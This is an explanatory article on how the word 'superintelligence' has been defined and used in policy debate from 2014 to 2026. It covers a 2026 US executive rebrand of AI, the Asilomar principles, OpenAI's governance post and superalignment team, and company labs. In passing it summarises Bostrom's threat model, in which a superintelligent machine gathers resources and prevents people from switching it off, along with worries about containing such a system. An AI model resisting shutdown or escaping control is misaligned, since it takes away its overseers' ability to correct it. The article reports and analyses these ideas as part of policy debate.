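# The term "superintelligence" in public and policy debate since 2014, and whether the choice of label shapes regulation

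## What superintelligence means and how it differs from AI

Superintelligence is a philosophical term for an intellect that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word its usual definition in a paper of the late 1990s, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought it to a wide readership. For most of that time it referred only to something hypothetical. Since September 2026, "Super Intelligence" (SI) has also been the US executive branch's official name for everything that American law calls artificial intelligence (AI).

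The two uses now conflict in ordinary political speech. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported on December 6 that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont had called on Congress to ban superintelligence. The same article mentions a Department of Energy announcement of awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science." In the government's usage, Sanders would be asking Congress to ban the software that the department is paying scientists to develop. Nobody takes him that way, because the word was already "an existing term of art," as Croxton (2026) put it in *'Super Intelligence'*, when the government adopted it. The conflict raises the question of whether a technology's name affects how governments regulate it. The answer depends partly on whether the competing names cover the same thing, and in this case they cover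 different things.

### Bostrom's definition and its forerunner

The British mathematician Irving John Good set out most of the idea of superintelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human ability far behind. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits the paper with the idea that later writers called the singularity.

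Good was, on the whole, enthusiastic about ultraintelligent machines. The paper's abstract opens by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. Good also expected it to be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Many who quote the passage leave out this condition, which appears in the fuller version that Gizmodo printed.

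Good's definition applies to machines and requires them to surpass every person in every intellectual activity. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, relaxed both conditions. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field," and he counted social skills and general wisdom among those fields, along with creativity in science. He left open what the intellect consists of, so a digital computer, a network of computers or a mass of cultured brain tissue could all qualify, conscious or not. He excluded companies and the scientific community, which can do many things no single person can, because they are not intellects and because one human brain outperforms them in many areas, such as real-time conversation.

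Most people now quote the definition in Bostrom's 2014 book, under which an intellect is superintelligent if it thinks far better than humans do "in virtually all domains of interest." As an IEEE overview of the subject notes, the words "virtually all" distinguish superintelligence from systems that beat people at a bounded set of tasks. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) made a similar point about why the definition has to include breadth, since computers have long outperformed people in narrow areas, from arithmetic to chess.

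One reason to say "virtually all" tasks rather than "all" is that some tasks have a ceiling. Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw, so no intellect can beat a competent human. The entry grades performance within a domain on a scale that rises from subhuman to par-human, weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman (better than every human by a significant margin) and optimal (impossible to improve). A superintelligence must then be strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every domain. This is stricter than Bostrom's wording, which allows a few gaps.

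Bostrom's book also defines superintelligence more loosely. Wilks quotes a passage in which superintelligences outperform the best current human minds "across many very general cognitive domains," and adds that Bostrom conceded the definition was vague. "Many" is much weaker than "virtually all." The difference matters now, though it hardly did in 2014, when no machine came near either standard.

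An intellect could be superior in different ways, and Bostrom distinguished three forms. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, sets them out:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. The outside world would seem very slow to it.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It is best at jobs that divide into parallel parts, and it improves when someone adds members or organizes them better.
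- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that are beyond other animals.

The guide illustrates the difference with a search for a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching together would find it only a bit sooner than one. It is much less obvious how to multiply the quality of a mind by ten. The forms therefore differ in what Bostrom called direct reach, the tasks each can already handle well, but they have the same indirect reach because each could eventually bring about the others.

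Companies do not count as superintelligent even under the collective form, because Bostrom defined it as far more capable than any existing group. AISafety.info explains that the term refers to hypothetical systems much more powerful than current human groups, and that a corporation is superintelligent only in a limited sense.

### AGI, ASI and 69 other people's terms

Two abbreviations often appear beside superintelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans across a broad range of cognitive tasks, though there is no agreed test for it. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is Bostrom's idea restricted to machines, and it is the usual term in bills and opinion surveys. People commonly treat the two as successive levels, with AGI at around human ability and ASI far above it. The government's "SI" covers systems below AGI as well as any that might lie beyond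 it, so it is not a level and could be confused with "ASI".

The literature has no settled vocabulary for advanced AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a 2023 literature review, covers 101 definitions of 69 terms. Some terms describe a system's form, and others describe the technical path to it, its effects on society or its dangerous capabilities. AGI and superintelligence belong mainly to the first group, where the review lists nineteen definitions of AGI and seven of superintelligence.

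The definitions in each list vary widely. The least demanding definition of AGI is a system that performs a broad range of tasks satisfactorily. The most demanding is an agent with a picture of the world "vastly more accurate than that of a human," at least in areas that matter when agents compete for resources, which already sounds like superintelligence. The ASI definitions all require a system to surpass some benchmark, but they disagree about how far. One requires the machine to surpass humans in all aspects of intelligence, while another requires this in nearly every intellectual sphere. A third describes systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI" without comparing them with humans, so any ambiguity about AGI carries over. The most demanding puts machines as far above people as people are above insects.

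A politician who promises to ban superintelligence, or a pollster who asks about it, could have any of these in mind. The Institute for Law & AI does not think such vagueness makes a term useless. People argue over what counts as "the environment," but environmental policy still exists. Measurement is a more awkward problem. Developers often test for human-like ability with exams written for humans, such as the bar exam, and critics doubt that passing means the same thing for a machine as for a person. People can therefore disagree about whether a system that meets the definition is years away or already on sale, and it is hard to settle the disagreement by examining the system.

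### What American law means by AI

Congress took a different approach to defining AI. The main federal definition dates from January 1, 2021 and stands at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), that is, in title 15 of the federal code. Under the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), the term means a machine-based system with the capacity, "for a given set of human-defined objectives," to make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments." A second sentence describes how such systems work. They use inputs from machines and people to do the following:

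- "perceive real and virtual environments";
- abstract those perceptions into models "through analysis in an automated manner";
- "use model inference to formulate options for information or action."

This definition doesn't set a level of skill, so a system that predicts badly still counts as AI. It also doesn't require a system to learn. The code defines machine learning separately, as an application of AI in which systems improve from data or experience without explicit programming, so learning systems are only some of those the law covers.

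The wording of the statutory definition has been stable while the politics around it changed. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* records an almost identical sentence in a recommendation on AI from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the statutory definition, and President Trump's 2026 order used it under the name Super Intelligence.

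So "AI" and "superintelligence" are different kinds of term. A comparison with aircraft may help. Something is an aircraft because of what it does, however slowly it flies, whereas it is supersonic only by comparison with the speed of sound. "AI" in the statute works like "aircraft": it names a class of systems by their function. "Superintelligence" works like "supersonic," and names a threshold. (The comparison flatters superintelligence, since physicists can measure the speed of sound and nobody has a comparable figure for human cognitive performance.)

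An engineer can usually tell from a program's design whether it is AI, but would have to test it against people in a great many fields to find out whether it is superintelligent. Improvement alone can make a system superintelligent, but it can't turn a system that isn't AI into AI. The two categories overlap only partly. A superintelligent computer system working toward goals that people set for it would be AI under the statute. Bostrom's cultured brain tissue probably would not be, because it is hard to call it machine-based. Nearly everything the statute covers falls far short of superintelligence, so calling all AI "Super Intelligence" misdescribes most of it.

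The Institute for Law & AI cites a study which found that AI researchers lean toward definitions based on technical function, while policymakers lean toward ones based on human-like performance. The study suggested that the second kind might steer policymaking toward future threats. By this distinction, Congress wrote the kind of definition researchers tend to prefer, while advocates of a ban on superintelligence are using the kind of term policymakers tend to prefer.

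### Three systems against the two definitions

The statutory definition of AI is broad enough to include an ordinary spam filter. People set the filter's objective, which is to keep junk out of the inbox. It compares each message with a model it has built from earlier mail, predicts whether the message is junk and moves it accordingly, which changes a virtual environment. A bare list of blocked addresses is more doubtful, because it involves no automated analysis that produces a model. The filter works far faster than any human clerk, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence excludes it because it does only one thing, however well it does it.

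A chess engine is AI on much the same grounds. People chose its objective, and it takes in a position, evaluates possible continuations and decides on a move. An engine whose programmers wrote all its rules by hand has a weaker claim under the statute's second sentence than one that learned from millions of games, though the absence of learning would not by itself exclude it. The engine meets one half of Bostrom's test because it greatly exceeds the best human players. But it does so in only one domain, and it cannot do even related tasks such as explaining the game or organizing a tournament.

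The strongest models of late 2026 are hard to classify, though not under the statute. They make predictions, recommendations and decisions toward objectives that people give them, so they meet the statutory definition of AI just as a spam filter does, and the term does not distinguish between the two.

Bostrom's definition does mark it, and well before late 2026 AI systems were finding things in parts of mathematics that people had missed. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system built on its Gemini language models, had found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Applying the mathematician Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 7 × 7, or 49. Mathematicians had been looking for reductions of this kind for more than half a century.

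Even many results like that do not settle whether a system is superintelligent. Suppose a model proved theorems that no mathematician could, but left half of a programmer's ordinary jobs unfinished. It would greatly exceed human performance in one domain and fall below it in another, and people could argue over how many such gaps "virtually all" allows.

Strength in one field is weak evidence of strength in another. A system that proves theorems no one had been able to prove may still be unable to keep a large piece of software running, and the phrase "virtually all" in the definition covers a system's weak areas as much as its strong ones.

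Mathematics is also an unusually favorable field for AI, because a proof checker can confirm a finished proof and failed attempts do little harm. A model that solved one in ten of the open problems it tried would be extraordinarily productive in research mathematics, even though the same success rate would be terrible in accounting.

Mathematical results alone cannot make the strongest models of late 2026 superintelligent under the "virtually all" wording. The case is easier to make under the looser wording, "many very general cognitive domains," but it depends on choices that Bostrom left open. Mathematics could count as one domain or as a hundred. The comparison could be with the best specialist in each field or with a typical adult, whom these systems surpassed in most academic subjects some time ago. A legislator who wanted to use the word in a law would have to settle these points. Representative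 Ted Lieu of California, in a post that Giella quotes, guaranteed that Congress would not use "SI" except for a frontier language model "close to" or at "the high bar of super intelligence." He treats the word as a threshold but does not specify how high the bar is or how close a model must come to it.

### How a label could affect regulation

Researchers who study the effects of wording distinguish two kinds of framing that people conflate in everyday talk. Equivalency framing presents the same information in different words. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90 in 100 people survive an operation or that 10 in 100 die, and patients may react differently to the two versions. Emphasis framing stresses different facts. A newspaper can present a planned march as a matter of free speech or as a risk to public order, and readers of the two versions learn different things.

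The switch from "AI" to "Super Intelligence" in federal documents is formally a pure case of equivalency, since both names refer to the same paragraph of the U.S. Code. In practice, the names may not be equivalent to readers, because few people know that paragraph. Someone who reads that an agency has adopted "Super Intelligence" could reasonably take the name as a statement about how capable the software is. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, notes that some experts call the new name "more aspirational than accurate," a criticism that makes sense only if people take the name as a claim.

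In Sanders's call for a ban, "superintelligence" refers to something different from the software in the agencies' documents, so a voter can consistently support the ban and accept that software. An experiment that changes one word in a survey question tests something close to equivalency framing. A campaign that talks about superintelligence and also warns of machines escaping human control changes the emphasis, so if opinion then shifts, the cause may be the warning rather than the word.

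A label could affect regulation in four ways. The first is through public opinion. The word changes what people imagine, which changes how much regulation they want, which puts pressure on the people they elect. Each of these steps can fail. For example, a person may find "superintelligence" more alarming than "AI" and still hold the same view on licensing or liability.

A label might also shape regulation by attracting lawmakers' attention, since politicians can take up a subject even if voters' views haven't changed. A striking word may lead to more speeches, hearings and bills about a technology, or draw attention toward future systems and away from those already in use. But lawmakers can hold hearings on a subject for years without passing a law.

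According to the Institute for Law & AI, terminology matters in a broad sense through effects like these, because a term brings analogies and assumptions into a debate. It matters in a narrow sense because definitions determine which systems a law covers and what an agency has authority to do. This third route, legal scope, is the most direct, and it depends more on the definition than on the name. The 2026 order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name?*, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. The word itself can also matter when a statute doesn't define it, because courts in many countries then rely on its ordinary meaning, which can shift with use.

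Official usage is the fourth route. The words agencies use in guidance, grant announcements and web pages can spread to the companies and reporters who deal with them, whether or not anyone has changed their mind about the technology. Some officials have enforced the new name in person. When a reporter asked in November whether a nationwide halt to flights might be related to AI, the secretary of homeland security, Markwayne Mullin, replied that "we call it 'SI' around here." Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, thought the exchange was almost a joke. Written usage is less consistent. Giella found a State Department page that introduces an international supply-chain initiative as the department's flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then uses "AI" four times later on the page.

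## The word in public debate from 2014 to 2022

Until 2014 few people outside a small circle used the word "superintelligence," and many of those who did were looking forward to the technology. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, described an online discussion group that the Extropy Institute, a Californian organization, ran in the 1990s. Its members were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to escape human limits such as aging, and they saw artificial superintelligence as a way to do it. Bostrom joined in 1996. His early work already treated superintelligent machines as dangerous, but he was writing mainly for other transhumanists.

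### Bostrom's book and its famous readers

*Superintelligence* started as one chapter of a general book on threats to human survival, but the chapter kept growing and Bostrom eventually moved it to a separate file. His argument builds on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. A machine that emerged from such an explosion might gather resources and stop people from switching it off, even if its goal were as harmless as winning a game, because both would help it win. Bostrom compared humanity's prospects with those of gorillas, which are close to extinction on a planet that a cleverer relative dominates.

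Most new readers first encountered the word alongside an argument about extinction, so it is hard to say how much of the alarm that followed came from the word itself.

Bostrom's book sold well for a dense work of philosophy. It ranked seventeenth on the New York Times list of best-selling science books for August 2014, and Oxford University Press marketed the 2016 paperback as a New York Times bestseller. Neither fact shows how many copies were sold, and seventeenth is a modest rank for a book this famous. The Economist's reviewer thought that much of it rested on speculation, but that the arrival of a second intelligent species deserved hard thinking even if it was remote. Bostrom wrote, "Many of the points made in this book are probably wrong," and added in an endnote that he didn't know which ones.

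The book's reputation probably owed more to the people who recommended it. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, promoted it on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes." The physicist Stephen Hawking warned that full artificial intelligence could "spell the end of the human race." Bill Gates recommended the book during a talk in China in March 2015 and asked how people could fail to see "what a huge challenge this is."

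Concern about AI could clearly spread without the word "superintelligence", since Musk and Hawking spoke of AI instead in the remarks that people kept quoting. Gates did use Bostrom's word, telling Reddit users in January 2015 that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence."

Counts of the word in books or newspapers are an unreliable measure of how far the idea had spread. They would leave out Hawking's warning, which did not use the word, but include articles that mocked the idea and, from 2020, reviews of a Hollywood comedy called *Superintelligence*. They also could not show whether readers understood the word in Bostrom's sense or simply as a grander name for AI.

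### The 2015 letter and the Asilomar principles

AI researchers had considered the subject before the book came out and mostly dropped it. In 2009 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the field's main professional association, convened a meeting at Asilomar, California, on the long-term effects of AI. Most of the participants doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen, and some worried that even holding the meeting might raise unfounded alarm. Bart Selman, who helped organize it, told Khatchadourian that the mood was "it's all academic—it's not going to happen."

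By January 2015 the mood had changed, partly because neural networks had improved much faster than researchers expected. The physicist Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, hosted a closed meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers, lawyers and people who worried about AI safety. The meeting led to an open letter in which many prominent researchers called for more work to make AI "robust and beneficial."

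That phrase probably helped collect signatures, because a researcher who thought superintelligence was centuries away could still want a driverless car to be robust. Musk pledged $10 million for AI safety research, and academics applied for it. Bostrom's institute at Oxford helped judge the applications and later received $1.5 million from Musk for a unit of its own.

The Future of Life Institute held a second conference at Asilomar in January 2017. CSER (2017), a Cambridge center that studies threats to human survival, described it as a sequel to the Puerto Rico meeting. Participants drew up 23 principles for developing AI. The word "superintelligence" appears only once in the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), in the last principle, "Common Good." Under that principle, superintelligence should be developed only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals," and for all of humanity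 "rather than one state or organization."

The principle doesn't define superintelligence or set a test for when a developer is close to it. It also assumes that building one could be acceptable. Some of the neighboring principles cover the same worry without using the word. One is a call for strict controls on systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves, and another is a caution against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. The principle on self-improvement would be more useful to a regulator because it describes something a system does rather than a level of ability.

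### Overpopulation on Mars and other objections

Most of the people who thought the danger overblown worked in AI. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, gave the best-known reply when he said he did not worry about evil AI for the same reason he did not worry about "overpopulation on Mars." Some AI researchers were more receptive. Booksellers print a review of Bostrom's book in which Nils Nilsson of Stanford, a pioneer of the field, said that "every intelligent person should read it."

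Ng's comparison implies that the problem is far away and that nobody can do useful work on it yet. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told Khatchadourian that "A.I. is eons away." Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, accused the worriers of a "Frankenstein complex." He accepted that the field would have to face these questions one day, but he had written a short paper on them decades earlier and concluded that the problem was too remote to think about productively.

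Bostrom's side had answers on both points. On timing, Bostrom cited a poll of AI researchers whose median answer put the chance of human-level AI by 2050 at 50%. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often told the story of how Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933. The physicist Leo Szilard read the remark in a newspaper the next day, was irritated by it, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an expert's dismissal can turn out to be wrong very quickly, but not how often that happens, and many predictions about AI have been too optimistic. Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty.

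Bostrom argued that early work could help because learning to control a superintelligence might take longer than learning to build one. He also doubted that there would be much warning. He thought researchers might work for decades to match a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then a "village idiot," and find the remaining distance to a genius trivial, because the brains of a village idiot and a genius are nearly identical. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell reversed Ng's comparison by describing a human race that is already working on a plan to move to Mars but has given no thought to what it will breathe there.

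The argument that superintelligence was too far off to discuss has held up poorly. Etzioni said in 2015 that nobody responsible expected "anything remotely like A.I." within five to ten years, and ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Another such forecast failed before the profile was in print. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted that it would take at least twenty years before machines could describe what was in a picture. A month later Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs, though Poggio replied that it only associated objects with words and did not understand what it saw. These cases suggest that a researcher's sense of what was decades away was a poor reason to drop the subject, though they don't prove that an intelligence explosion will happen.

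Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, raised a different objection that doesn't depend on dates. In a 2017 essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he argued that intelligence is a bundle of many abilities rather than a single scale, and that different minds have different mixtures. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but it makes little sense to ask whether the squirrel is smarter overall. If Kelly is right, "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning.

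Bostrom's definition largely holds up against Kelly's point because it compares a system with people domain by domain, which doesn't require a common scale. Someone who beats you at chess, tennis and cooking is better than you at all three, however you weigh them against each other. Kelly's point matters when a system is better than people in some fields and worse in others, as every impressive AI system was in 2017. It also weakens Bostrom's picture of the mouse, the village idiot and the genius, which does place minds along a single line.

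Other critics, including many researchers, were less concerned with whether superintelligence was possible and saw talk of it as a distraction from privacy, unemployment and weapons. Bostrom feared the opposite, that interest in these nearer problems "would swallow up the concerns for the longer term," although he allowed that treating them all as parts of one subject might be useful.

### What officials did with it

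When governments began to publish reports on AI, they largely took the critics' side. In October 2016 the Obama White House released the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, did not avoid the subject. It described the intelligence explosion, mentioned the fears of "some influential industry leaders" and concluded that concerns about "super-intelligent General AI" should have "little impact on current policy." (General AI was its name for AGI.)

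One reason was that the council thought General AI was at least decades away, in agreement with what it took to be the consensus of experts in industry. The officials who signed the covering letter thought it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed broad human intelligence within twenty years. Ten years later, that forecast already looks doubtful.

The council's other, better reason was that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. It said that work on existing security, privacy and safety problems would build the skills to handle worse ones, and that the government could fund longer-term research in the meantime. If so, officials don't need to decide who is right about superintelligence. But the argument fails if some policy makes sense only when the fears are justified, and a limit on developing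 the most capable systems is an obvious candidate. Such a limit was easy to overlook in 2016 because no company had a system that seemed to need one.

In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) criticized a line in which White House officials noted that many people compared the promise of AI to advances in mobile computing. He suspected that the officials knew this understated AI's impact and had chosen the comparison to avoid alarming the public. If he was right, officials were already choosing mild language about AI for its effect, but he was guessing at their motives.

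In 2017, Britain's House of Lords appointed a cross-party Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which heard from 57 witnesses in person and received 223 written submissions. In its report, *AI in the UK* (2018), the committee said it had discussed "superintelligent machines which far surpass our own cognitive abilities" but believed the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing." It limited the inquiry to narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, except where it stated otherwise. Some witnesses had told the committee that the threat of superintelligence was remote and distracted from more immediate problems. AI researchers also feared a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops.

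The committee also noted that many computer scientists preferred "machine learning" to "artificial intelligence" because the phrase is more precise and less likely to mislead the public. The members kept "artificial intelligence" anyway, "for all its difficult baggage," mainly because the field is broader than machine learning and partly because the public knew the name. A survey for the Royal Society had found that 76 percent of people had heard of computers that recognize speech and answer questions, while only 9 percent had heard the term "machine learning."

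The committee also decided that regulation specific to AI was "not appropriate at this stage." It thought existing regulators were best placed to deal with AI in their own sectors. Someone could hold that view while taking Bostrom's fears seriously, so the decision is hard to attribute to the committee's dismissal of superintelligence.

The warnings had reached the committee. One of its members quoted Musk and Hawking as background when presenting the report in SCL's *AI*, an article for technology lawyers. A critic in The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* cited Hawking, Musk and Gates against the committee and suggested that the Lords "might be missing the existential risk in the room." The British government moved some way toward that view before ChatGPT, though without the word "superintelligence", when its National AI Strategy of 2021 promised to take the long-term risk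 of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. The Lords came back to the older word in January 2026, in a debate that Parallel Parliament (2026) lists as "Superintelligent AI."

California's legislature went further than Washington or London, at least formally. In April 2018, State Assembly member Kevin Kiley introduced a resolution supporting the Asilomar principles. Kiley told Techwire that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had signed the principles and that Musk and Hawking had endorsed them. Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018) lists 73 sponsors. The Senate passed the resolution unanimously on August 30.

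The California Legislature's resolution *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reprints all 23 principles, so a state legislature had formally endorsed a sentence about how to develop superintelligence four years before ChatGPT. But the lawmakers voted on the principles as a package, and most of them concern matters such as safety, privacy and shared prosperity. Kiley said one hope for the resolution was that it would help California keep its "competitive edge" in AI. The vote does not show that the members had a view on superintelligence.

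The vote also did not change what any company had to do. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) called the vote historic but acknowledged that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations." When a legislator proposed an almost identical resolution more than six years later, the principles were as relevant as they had been in 2017, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. In those years, no Californian official had needed to decide whether a system was superintelligent in order to apply the principles.

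## Companies, campaigners and governments use the word, 2023 to 2026

Six months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI began to use Bostrom's word in policy proposals. Three of its founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, signed *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short post published on May 22. They described superintelligence as future AI systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI," wording the Institute for Law & AI included in the definitions it collected that year. They also wrote that within ten years AI systems might exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. It isn't clear whether they considered such a system superintelligent or only close to it.

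The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* noted that the three OpenAI leaders had not defined the term any further. The Independent's *ChatGPT creator says AI ‘superintelligence’ is impossible to stop* said AGI was "also known as superintelligence," although the only distinction OpenAI had drawn was between those two terms.

### A line between future systems and current products

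Altman and his co-authors wanted the leading developers to coordinate, either by joining a government-created project or by agreeing to cap how fast AI capability could grow each year. They expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, with authority to audit and restrict any AI effort above a threshold of capability or computing power. They wanted no licenses or audits below the threshold. They argued that current systems carried about as much risk as other internet technologies, and that applying the same oversight to them would "water down the focus" on the dangerous ones.

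The word therefore separated what OpenAI wanted governments to regulate strictly from everything OpenAI was selling. This was convenient for the company, but the distinction can still be sound, since rules for machines that might overpower humanity would be absurd for a 2023 chatbot. Applying the distinction in practice would require a numerical threshold. The founders suggested tracking computing power and energy use, which an inspector could measure without deciding whether a system was superintelligent.

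They also explained why they were building something they thought might kill people. They expected enormous benefits, and thought stopping would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" because the cost of building a superintelligence was falling every year and more groups were trying. A real halt would take something like global surveillance, and they doubted even that would work.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a research team to work out within four years how to control "superintelligence", or systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. In a footnote, the team said it wrote "superintelligence rather than AGI to stress a much higher capability level." It was uncertain how fast the technology would develop, so it aimed at the harder target.

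The distinction also had a technical reason. Developers usually train chatbots to behave by having people judge their answers. This works while the judges can tell a good answer from a bad one, but the team expected it to fail with systems much smarter than the judges. The team planned to build an AI researcher of roughly human ability, check that it was trustworthy, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power to work on the stronger systems. In this context "superintelligence" has a fairly practical meaning, since it begins around the point where human supervision stops working.

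Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team together, both left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team before its four years were up.

### The Security Council and Rishi Sunak

On July 18, 2023, two weeks after OpenAI announced the team, the UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI, chaired by the British foreign secretary, James Cleverly. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI and named the atomic energy agency as one possible model. But most of the dangers he described were nearer ones, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons that choose their own targets.

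Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, an outside expert, talked about superintelligence at the UN Security Council. He said that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term, and that people had not yet given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them. The other expert, Jack Clark of Anthropic, argued that governments could not leave AI development to private companies alone. Russia's representative questioned whether the council was the right place to discuss the subject. The council passed no resolution.

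Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, used the word in a speech in London on October 26, a week before he hosted an international summit on AI safety. He started with risks such as terrorism, fraud and cyberattacks. He then said that in the "most unlikely but extreme cases," humanity could lose control of AI completely, through the kind people sometimes call "super intelligence." He told his listeners not to lose sleep over this risk.

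In the same speech, Sunak announced a government institute to test advanced models and said that Britain would not rush to regulate. He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. He evidently took superintelligence seriously enough to mention it in a major speech, but saw it as a reason for research rather than legislation. The word itself probably didn't lead to the institute, since he used it once and said "AI" almost everywhere else.

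### A name for companies and laboratories

In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever started a company called Safe Superintelligence Inc. The company said that superintelligence was "within reach" and that it had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence." Its founding statement does not define that product. ABC News' *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"* explained the term as AI systems that are smarter than humans, without specifying in what respects.

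Sutskever came closer to a definition in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to The AI Corner's *Ilya Sutskever’s New Playbook for AGI*, he agreed with Patel that a mind able to learn every job is already superintelligent, even if it can't yet do every job when it starts work. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, but under the definition Sutskever accepted, a system could be superintelligent while still doing most things badly, provided it learned fast enough. This is closer to what Bostrom called indirect reach, the tasks that an intellect could eventually accomplish.

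Mark Zuckerberg gave the word a much friendlier meaning. His company, Meta, renamed its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025. In a July 30 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, he announced that developing superintelligence was "now in sight." He did not say what a system would have to do to qualify, and wrote mostly about who would have it and how they would use it. Everyone would own a personal superintelligence that "knows us deeply" and helps them reach their goals, have adventures and be better friends, probably through devices such as glasses that see and hear what the wearer does. Zuckerberg contrasted this with companies that wanted to automate all valuable work and leave humanity to "live on a dole of its output."

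The letter does mention "novel safety concerns," and Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. Even so, the letter reads oddly beside Bostrom's book. If every owner of the glasses had a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, it would change much more than their friendships. The letter doesn't make clear whether Zuckerberg meant something well short of that, or meant the word in Bostrom's sense and chose to describe the gentlest uses.

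Microsoft gave more explanation when Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its consumer AI business, announced a superintelligence team in November 2025. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) placed superintelligence far above AGI, as most people do. He then wrote that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to how to contain such a system, which would have to stay under control forever as it kept improving itself.

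Suleyman proposed instead to build what he called "humanist superintelligence." He described it as very advanced AI that always works "in service of" people, tends to specialize in particular domains and has limited autonomy. His main example was a Microsoft medical system. He reported that it solved 85 percent of the difficult diagnostic puzzles published in the New England Journal of Medicine, whereas human doctors solved about 20 percent at most and ordered many more expensive tests.

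That is a remarkable result in one field. The system is superhuman in the way a chess engine is, with more obvious benefits, and Bostrom's definition excludes both. Suleyman's safety argument depends on this change of meaning. A specialized system with little freedom to act is probably easier to contain than a general one, but that is because it isn't a superintelligence in the sense that worried him a few paragraphs earlier. He also described humanist superintelligence as AI that "can't open a Pandora's Box," which makes safety part of the definition, but a builder would still have to find out whether a particular machine met it.

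The caution had a commercial side. In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025), Suleyman said "We cannot just accelerate at all costs" and called doing so a "crazy suicide mission." But when Goldman and Kahn asked him about the White House's push for faster AI and less regulation, he said its AI adviser, David Sacks, was "totally right, we should accelerate," within limits that prevented harm. Their article, *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (2025), included their judgment that the word "superintelligence" was, for now, "better marketing than science."

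### What was wrong with "AGI"

Executives had a particular reason to be tired of "AGI," because two of the largest companies in the industry had written it into a contract. Siegler, in *The Endless Rebranding of AI*, summarized the problem in July 2025 with the help of reporting by Steven Levy in *Wired*. OpenAI could deny Microsoft its newest technology if two things happened:

- OpenAI's board decided that a model had reached AGI, which the company's charter defines as a highly autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work." Microsoft could object only by suing.
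- The board also decided that the model was "sufficient AGI," meaning that it could generate enough profit to reward Microsoft and the other investors, upwards of $100 billion. Microsoft had to agree to this finding but could not unreasonably withhold its agreement.

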